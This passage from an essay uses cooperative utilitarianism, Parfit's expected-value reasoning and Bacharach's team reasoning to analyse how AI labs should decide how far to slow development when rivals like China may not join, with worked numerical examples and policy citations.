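| Slowdown by A and B | C keeps its pace | C slows by half as much | C speeds up by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three months | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Nine months | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Eighteen months | 40% | 12% | 40% |

If C keeps its pace, A and B should slow by nine months, because slowing by eighteen would put C six months ahead. But C may depend on copying A and B, so that each month they slow delays C by half a month. An eighteen-month slowdown then delays C by nine months and leaves A and B three months ahead, so eighteen months is best. If C instead treats any slowdown as its chance to win and arrives six months sooner, even a nine-month slowdown would let it get there first. A and B should then slow by only three months.

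Under COP, A and B should slow by eighteen months in every case, because that would be best if C slowed too. Act consequentialism allows A and B not to slow at all, because if either one is racing, the world reaches the dangerous level in a year whatever the other does.

The best length for the slowdown also depends on how far behind C is. If C were six months behind and kept its pace, a nine-month slowdown would put C in the lead, and three months would be best. If C were two years behind, A and B could safely slow down by eighteen months.

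How long a group of labs can slow down depends on its lead over the nearest holdout, so it matters how many labs join. Suppose a fourth lab, D, is as careless as C but only four months behind, and also refuses to cooperate. A and B can then slow by three months but not by nine, however far back C is. If D joins them, all three can slow by nine. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so any one of them can slow by only a few months before another takes the lead. If they slowed together, they could use their whole lead over China.

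These plans all assume that C is more dangerous than A and B. If C adopted the safety methods that A and B published, and its chance of causing a catastrophe fell to 15 per cent, A and B should slow by eighteen months even if C kept its pace and overtook them.

### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his September essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if they slowed by more. Amodei expects the Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

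How much American labs can slow down depends on the size of their lead over Chinese developers. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimates that lead at six to nine months. He thinks it could be closer to eighteen if Chinese developers weren't distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs). Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead Chhabra estimates is shorter than that. A longer lead would give American labs more time to spend on safety, which helps explain why Amodei's plan for a slower pace also asks Washington to keep advanced chips from China.

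The lead in months may also be the wrong measure. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If so, American labs could give up some of their lead to work on safety and then match China's speed with a fraction of their computing power. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its computing power and American companies can't.

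In a November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, so he doesn't regard a Chinese lead as the worst outcome. Mowshowitz notes that the essay also says there are other ways to restrain China, and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

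### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project would begin with the pause that Amodei rejects. It would resume development only if talks with China on a joint slowdown failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Lifland adds that in that case the United States should also look for ways to slow China, so the Project's fallback resembles the approach Amodei would take from the start.

A pause need not use up more of the lead than a slowdown does. In the example, A and B could stop for three months to negotiate with C and, if the talks failed, slow down by another six. This would use nine months of their lead, the same as a steady slowdown, and leave them three months ahead if C kept its pace. Amodei's limit on slowing therefore allows a short pause. It rules out continuing a pause after the lead is gone, but so does the Project's plan if China is still racing.

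A disadvantage of pausing early is that the same months might be more useful later. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models. If they could learn even more from next year's, a group that can pause for only nine months might do better to keep some of that time for later.

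### How long safety work needs

Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time labs need. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright.

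Suppose a deal with C would give everyone several years for safety work and lower the chance of catastrophe to 5 per cent, but the talks have only a 10 per cent chance of success. If a nine-month slowdown lowers the risk from 30 to 20 per cent, the chance of a deal lowers it by only 1.5 points more. But if safety work is so slow that nine months lowers the risk only to 28 per cent, the chance of a deal lowers it by a further 2.3 points. The talks, though they will probably fail, then reduce the risk more than the 2 points gained by using the whole lead to slow down.

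The Project has also estimated how much time Anthropic's measures and proposals would gain. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The Project expects more from making labs wait before they use a new model to develop later ones:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
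|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the 2 to 3 day figure is slightly too low. The figures for the longer wait are medians of wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The 14-day figures assume the wait continues throughout takeoff, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Anthropic has adopted that wait only as an experiment.

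Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These estimates don't independently confirm the Project's, since they use the same model, but both sets fall well short of Amodei's extra year or two.

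Some critics think slowing down isn't enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop because he can't see the edge. The comparison is apt if extra time wouldn't help labs find out where the danger lies, but Amodei thinks it would.

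Fear of China doesn't explain why the measures are so small. If Chhabra is right that America leads by six to nine months, even the wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead. The Project recommends a longer wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A lab acting alone has a better excuse for a short wait, because its closest rivals are other American companies.

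### Whether China's choice is fixed

Slower American progress might slow China whether or not China agreed to anything. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Chhabra's figures support this, since they imply that distillation has removed at least half of the lead America would otherwise have. *America First* describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model and asks whether it could control the pace of AI progress on its own. Even if China couldn't overtake America by copying, it might still catch up.

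China may not be trying to win the race to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders accept being a year or two behind in models and hope to compensate by deploying AI faster in robots, drones and weapons. On this view, they don't really believe in superintelligence, so an American slowdown needn't make them rush to build it. That could change if American warnings convinced them that superintelligence was near.

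China's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. These reactions are good evidence that China dislikes an offer tied to chip restrictions, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse a deal under which both countries slowed down, since the essay didn't offer one on those terms.

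Export controls may therefore give the willing developers more time by lengthening their lead, but they may also make the holdout less likely to join. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.

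Talks are one way to find out whether China's choice can be influenced. Before the September dialogue between America and China, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the two countries should share their fears of losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate its pace. It didn't expect a treaty, but thought it would be foolish not to see whether progress was possible. Scott Bessent, who had said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, was to lead the American side. Amodei has since welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far easier to agree on than a slowdown, but it shows that China will make some agreements about AI safety.

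China also has to judge whether American labs are holdouts. If the labs' leaders call a pause undesirable, Chinese officials may conclude that no offer from China would bring one about. An early pause like the one Lifland proposes could help persuade them otherwise.

### What a holdout excuses

Some developer will almost always refuse to slow down. If labs that are willing to slow down are allowed to adjust their plans to those that refuse, it seems any lab can excuse racing by pointing to one that refuses.

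But other developers should give up only as much restraint as the holdout's behaviour makes necessary. In the example, if C keeps its pace, A and B are right to reject an eighteen-month slowdown, but C's pace doesn't justify rejecting a nine-month one, since they would still be ahead. Nor does it justify A racing against B if B is ready to slow down with A.

C's refusal also gives A and B no reason to neglect precautions that take little time, such as admitting outside evaluators, and it makes some precautions more urgent. Parrack warns that the American lead is illusory if China can steal models or algorithms overnight, and argues that a slower pace would give labs time to guard against this theft.

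Competition with China should also excuse less speed as the American lead grows. If better security and an end to distillation lengthened that lead from nine months to eighteen, labs that had cited China as their reason for speed would have nine more months to use for safety. They could commit in advance to slowing further if this happened. If a lab campaigned for a longer lead but refused to use any of it for safety, others would have good reason to doubt that it was racing because of China.

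The objection still has some force because the labs often estimate the lead themselves. Bauschard observes that one country can be ahead in benchmark scores while another is ahead in robotics, manufacturing or cyber defence. A lab that wants to race can choose whichever measure makes its rival look closest. The excuse would be harder to abuse if someone without a stake in the race measured the lead, using a standard chosen beforehand.

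### Plans the law may forbid

Competition law may rule out some of the best plans. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that American courts could treat an agreement between labs to pause as a restriction on output that violates the Sherman Act. Another statute partly protects joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Willing labs may therefore find it legally safer to test each other's models than to slow down together, even if slowing down would do more good. Felstead suggests that Congress could permit restrictions tied to specific dangers, with time limits and outside review. If the government instead required every American lab to slow down, as Lifland and colleagues propose, the labs wouldn't need an agreement, and American holdouts would have to slow down too.

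## What a lab should do when it cannot tell who will join

Regan's theory requires a lab to be right about which other labs are willing to cooperate, but the lab may have only a rough idea when it decides whether to begin a training run. It may then hold back alone, or race when another lab was willing to hold back too.

### The right act and the sensible act

Parfit's 1988 draft distinguishes objective rightness, which depends on the facts, from subjective rightness, which depends on what the agent has reason to believe. If lab A pauses because it has excellent evidence that lab B will join, but B backs out, A's restraint may be subjectively right and objectively wrong. Unreasonable beliefs don't count, so a lab that has talked itself into believing the worst about its rivals can't use that belief as an excuse.

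Parfit thinks objective rightness comes first in a moral theory, as its ideal, but has little practical importance. When people act, they can't distinguish the truth from what they have reason to believe, so they can't aim at the truth instead.

It might seem that the subjectively right act is whichever act is most likely to be objectively right. Parfit's mine-shaft case shows that this is wrong. Floodwater is rising around ten trapped miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Rescuers have time to close one gate:

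| | Men in shaft A | Men in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close Gate 1** | 10 saved | 0 saved | 5 |
| **Close Gate 2** | 0 saved | 10 saved | 5 |
| **Close Gate 3** | 9 saved | 9 saved | 9 |

The rescuers should close Gate 3, although they know it isn't the best act. Wherever the men are, one of the other gates would save all ten.

Parfit's footnote refers to a case in Regan's endnotes that uses the same numbers, but in which the unknown fact is what another agent, Poof, will do. Whiff can push his button, leave it alone or "override". Overriding is worth 9 whatever Poof does. Each of Whiff's other options is worth 10 if it matches Poof's choice and 0 if it doesn't. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, he should override. Regan uses the case to show that under any consequentialist theory, sensible practical advice sometimes means giving up on the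 best result.

A lab may have a middle course of this kind. Suppose C is racing, and A can start a pause that ends after a month. This short pause is worth 6.5 to A if B holds back and 3.5 if B races. Whatever B does, A has a better option, since full restraint is worth 7 if B holds back and racing is worth 4 if B races. But if B is equally likely to do either, the short pause has an expected value of 5, compared with 4.5 for full restraint and 3 for racing. With these invented numbers, the short pause is the sensible choice as long as B's chance of holding back is between 10 and 75 per cent.

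### How likely a partner has to be

Often A will have to choose between racing and holding back. On Parfit's account, an act consequentialist should then choose the act with the greater expected value, which A finds by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose C is certain to race and B will hold back with probability p:

- If A holds back, the expected value is 7p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 5p.
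- If A races, the expected value is 2p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 2p.

Holding back is better for A when p, the probability that B holds back, is more than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A should therefore sometimes hold back even when B will probably race.

If C might hold back too, A needs less confidence in either rival. Suppose B and C each hold back independently with probability q. Holding back has an expected value of 2 + 10q − 2q², and racing has an expected value of 4 − 4q + 7q². Holding back is better when q is more than about 0.16. At that point there is still a 71 per cent chance that both rivals will race, so a lab that expects its rivals to race may still do better by holding back.

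But if B and C always make the same choice, rather than choosing independently, A should hold back only if the chance that they both hold back is more than 40 per cent. The threshold is this high because A's restraint adds only 3 when both rivals hold back, and the case where it adds 5, when exactly one does, can't happen.

The thresholds also rise as lone restraint becomes costlier:

| Value when only one lab holds back | Needed chance for B, if C races | Needed chance for each of B and C, if independent |
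|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 (original) | 29% | 16% |
| 0 | 36% | 21% |
| −10 | 45% | 28% |
| −100 | 49% | 33% |

However bad lone restraint is, the first threshold never goes above a half and the second never goes above a third, because racing carries the same danger as holding back. If A races and B turns out to have held back, B is left alone in its restraint.

That limit disappears if the outcome is worse when A holds back alone than when any other lab does, perhaps because A is the most careful lab. Suppose C is racing, and the outcome when B holds back alone is still worth 2. If the outcome when A holds back alone is worth 0, A should hold back only if the chance that B will too is more than 44 per cent. If it is worth −10, the chance has to be more than 74 per cent. An unusually careful lab may therefore need good evidence that another lab will join it, while a less careful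 one should be ready to hold back on weaker evidence.

A could also try to find out what B will do before choosing. With C racing and p at 2/7, holding back and racing both have an expected value of about 3.4 for A. If A knew B's choice in advance, it could make the same choice, which would raise the expected value to about 4.9. Asking B would be worthwhile even if it left the world worse off by as much as 1.4. If p were only 5 per cent, the information would add 0.25 to the expected value.

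### Whether expected value makes the theory unnecessary

Parfit thinks these methods deal with Regan's problem in practice, because each agent can expect the others to aim for the outcome that stands out as best. The three labs wouldn't need to be confident of this. If each lab thinks each rival is 50% likely to hold back, holding back has an expected value of 6.5 and racing has an expected value of 3.75.

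Game theorists call a choice like Whiff and Poof's a Hi-Lo game. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, report that the overwhelming majority of people in experiments choose the better option. But they point out that standard game theory can't explain why, because a player who expects the other to choose the worse option does best by choosing it too.

That difficulty remains when labs use probabilities. Suppose A, B and C would all like to pause, but each gives each rival only a 5 per cent chance of holding back. All three then race, as each expected. If their evidence supported those forecasts, all three acted rightly, both subjectively and objectively, and common value is still 4. Parfit can reply that the labs should have expected more restraint from one another, but act consequentialism doesn't give them a reason to, because B would be right to race if B expected A to race.

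In *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, Chappell argues that Regan's theory keeps an advantage here. If Whiff and Poof each know only that the other satisfies cooperative utilitarianism, they are certain to reach the best outcome. They have no such guarantee if they know only that the other satisfies act utilitarianism, because they might expect each other to push but might equally expect each other not to. Chappell thinks something has gone wrong if two people who know that the other is successfully following the correct moral theory can still fail to reach the best outcome.

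This is an advantage, but it depends on a lot of information. A lab satisfies Regan's theory only if it is right about who its partners are, so if A knows that B satisfies the theory, A already knows that B has judged A correctly. A is more likely to know only that B is *trying* to follow the theory, and B could fail.

One of Chappell's readers, Neil, pointed out that if the button works only for a moment, cooperative utilitarians who are still identifying their partners will miss the chance, while act utilitarians might push in time. Chappell admitted that just forming the required belief, without any inquiry, might take too long.

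An act consequentialist might try to get the advantage by using Regan's procedure to find the subjectively right act, but Regan thinks this misses the point. For an act consequentialist, which act is best doesn't depend on the procedure used to find it, whereas in Regan's theory the right act is whichever one the procedure selects.

### Planning for a team that may not turn up

The game theorist Michael Bacharach worked out how partners could plan together when they don't know how many of them there are. His theory is a form of team reasoning, in which each person asks "What should *we* do?" instead of "What should I do?". Each person finds the combination of acts that would be best for the team and does their part in it.

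Wanting what is best for the group doesn't guarantee cooperation. Gold and Sugden consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player now tries to maximise the players' average payoff instead of their own. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 6 if neither does. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but the players now face the same problem as Whiff and Poof. Both cooperating and both defecting are stable, because a player who switches alone lowers the average to 5.

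Gold and Sugden classify Regan's theory as "restricted" team reasoning, which applies when the members know who is outside the team. Bacharach's "circumspect" version applies when each person belongs to the team only with some probability. The members choose a plan that assigns an act to everyone. They know that only actual members will follow it, so they judge it by its expected value, including the cases where few people take part.

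Suppose each of the three labs has an even chance of being willing, independently of the others, and any unwilling lab races. The willing labs could all plan to hold back or all plan to race:

| Number of willing labs | Chance | Value if the willing hold back | Value if the willing race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 4 | 4 |
| One | 3/8 | 2 | 4 |
| Two | 3/8 | 7 | 4 |
| Three | 1/8 | 10 | 4 |
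| **Expected value** | | **5.125** | **4** |

The willing labs should hold back, even though there is a 3/8 chance that only one will do so. In general, holding back is the better plan when each lab's chance of being willing is more than one in three. This threshold is calculated from the group's point of view, so it includes the chance that A is unwilling. If A takes its own willingness as given and counts only its uncertainty about B and C, the threshold falls to about 21 per cent.

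This calculation uses the chance that B is *willing*, whereas an act consequentialist uses the chance that B will *hold back*. These chances can differ greatly. If each lab has an even chance of being willing but everyone expects even the willing labs to race, act consequentialists will race and get 4, while team reasoners will hold back and can expect 5.125.

Team reasoning can also prevent too much restraint. Suppose each lab has a 20 per cent chance of being willing, and the willing labs are all holding back. Given that A is willing, the expected value is 3.92 if it holds back with any other willing labs and 3.48 if it alone switches to racing. An act consequentialist would therefore keep holding back, even though the value would be 4 if all the willing labs raced.

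Bacharach's version keeps the central idea of Regan's theory, that the willing should choose as partners, but gives up the guarantee of the best result. It also requires the willing labs to have similar estimates of how many labs are willing. If lab A thinks each rival has a 50 per cent chance of being willing and lab B thinks 10 per cent, they may follow different plans.

Regan also differs from Bacharach in holding that everyone ought to cooperate with whoever else is willing. Bacharach says only what is rational for someone who already thinks of herself as part of the team, and he treats whether she does as a matter of psychology. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma may notice that both players would gain by cooperating, or she may notice that the other could double-cross her. A lab that thinks mainly about betrayal may never ask what the labs should do together. Bacharach wouldn't call that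 irrational, but Regan would say the lab has failed in its duty.

### Whether a lab's choice is evidence about its rivals

A might also hold back when it is unsure whether B will, because A's decision may be a clue to B's. The two labs may hire similar people, read the same research and face similar investors.

Suppose C is racing and A gives B a 25 per cent chance of holding back. By the earlier calculation A should race, since racing has an expected value of 3.5 and holding back 3.25. But suppose A also thinks its own choice is evidence about B's, and that it should put B's chance of holding back at 60 per cent if it holds back itself and 20 per cent if it races. Then holding back has an expected value of 5 and racing 3.6. Evidential decision theorists would use the second calculation and hold back. Causal decision theorists would use the first and race, because A's choice has no effect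 on B's.

Regan comes nearest to this question when he discusses an argument that Whiff should push his button because, if he does, Poof will push too. Poof is an act-utilitarian, the argument goes, so he will match whatever Whiff does. Regan replies that this doesn't follow. When neither pushes, Poof satisfies act-utilitarianism, but he might still have left his button alone if Whiff had pushed. The argument has to assume that Poof *would* respond correctly to either choice, and nothing in the example supports that. Regan's reply works against anyone who mistakes similarity for influence, but it doesn't refute an evidential decision theorist, who claims only that the two choices tend to go together.

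In both cooperative utilitarianism and team reasoning, B is a good partner for A if B will do its part, even if B is nothing like A. A doesn't treat its own decision as evidence of how likely B is to be willing. When the best plan gives A and B different parts, a lab that expects similar labs to choose alike will never find it.

### When several plans are equally good

Labs that know they are all willing to cooperate can still fail if they have more than one best plan. Suppose labs A and B would achieve a value of 10 by both pausing in January or both pausing in March, but nothing by pausing in different months. If they can't communicate and neither month stands out, they have an even chance of picking the same one.

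Regan draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work to explain how people can improve those odds. If two people have to write the same word, "heads" or "tails", most will write "heads" because it stands out. If they have to name the same baseball player from Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax, anyone who knows the game will choose Koufax, because he was a pitcher and the others were hitters. These cues don't change how good each outcome is, and they help only because each person expects the other to notice them.

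The problem is harder when the partners have to do different things, as in Regan's case where the best result requires exactly one agent to push. Two labs would be in this position if it were best for one of them to go on training advanced models for safety research while the other held back:

| | B holds back | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | 4 |
| **A trains** | 4 | 0 |

If the labs have no way to decide who trains, they can choose among several methods:

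| Method | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Each lab chooses at random, with even odds | 2.75 |
| Both hold back | 3 |
| Each separately gives itself an 80% chance of holding back | 3.2 |
| One shared coin toss decides which lab trains | 4 |

Holding back together is better than guessing, so Regan thinks partners should sometimes settle for an inferior plan they can all identify. In the third method, which Smart suggested, each lab holds back with probability r. The expected value is then 8r − 5r², which is highest when r is 0.8. But Regan shows that once B is using those odds, the expected value is 3.2 whatever A does. Act consequentialism therefore gives A no reason to use them too, and Regan concludes that Smart was really recommending cooperative utilitarianism. A shared coin toss does better than separate ones because it ensures that exactly one lab holds back.

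Partners who face the same choice repeatedly can use precedent. If A happened to train and B happened to hold back last time, each can do the same again. They can also take turns. In a version of Regan's lawn example, people have 1,000 chances a year to cross the grass, and it would be best if they took 100 of them. If 100 people have ten chances each, each can cross once a year.

Holdouts can even make the problem easier. Regan notes that if 100 selfish people will cross the lawn whatever happens, everyone else knows to stay off. Similarly, if C will keep training advanced models and let outsiders use them for safety research, A and B may both be able to hold back without deciding which of them should train.

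Otherwise, A and B need a rule that gives them both the same answer. "The lab with the better safety team should train" fails if each thinks its own team is better. A coin toss would work, and so would an announcement, even a non-binding one, by a government or an outside evaluator. Once each willing lab expects the other to follow the announcement, its best response is to do the same. An announcement could be especially useful if competition law prevents the labs from discussing their roles with each other.

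Real labs would probably care which of them got to train, because that lab would gain experience and perhaps a lead. They would have less to argue about if the lab that trained had to share its safety results and couldn't sell the models it built. They should also settle in advance what happens if they can't agree on roles by a certain date. With the values in the table, both should then hold back, which gives them 3. That is less than they could have had but much better than the 0 they would get if each decided it was the one to train.
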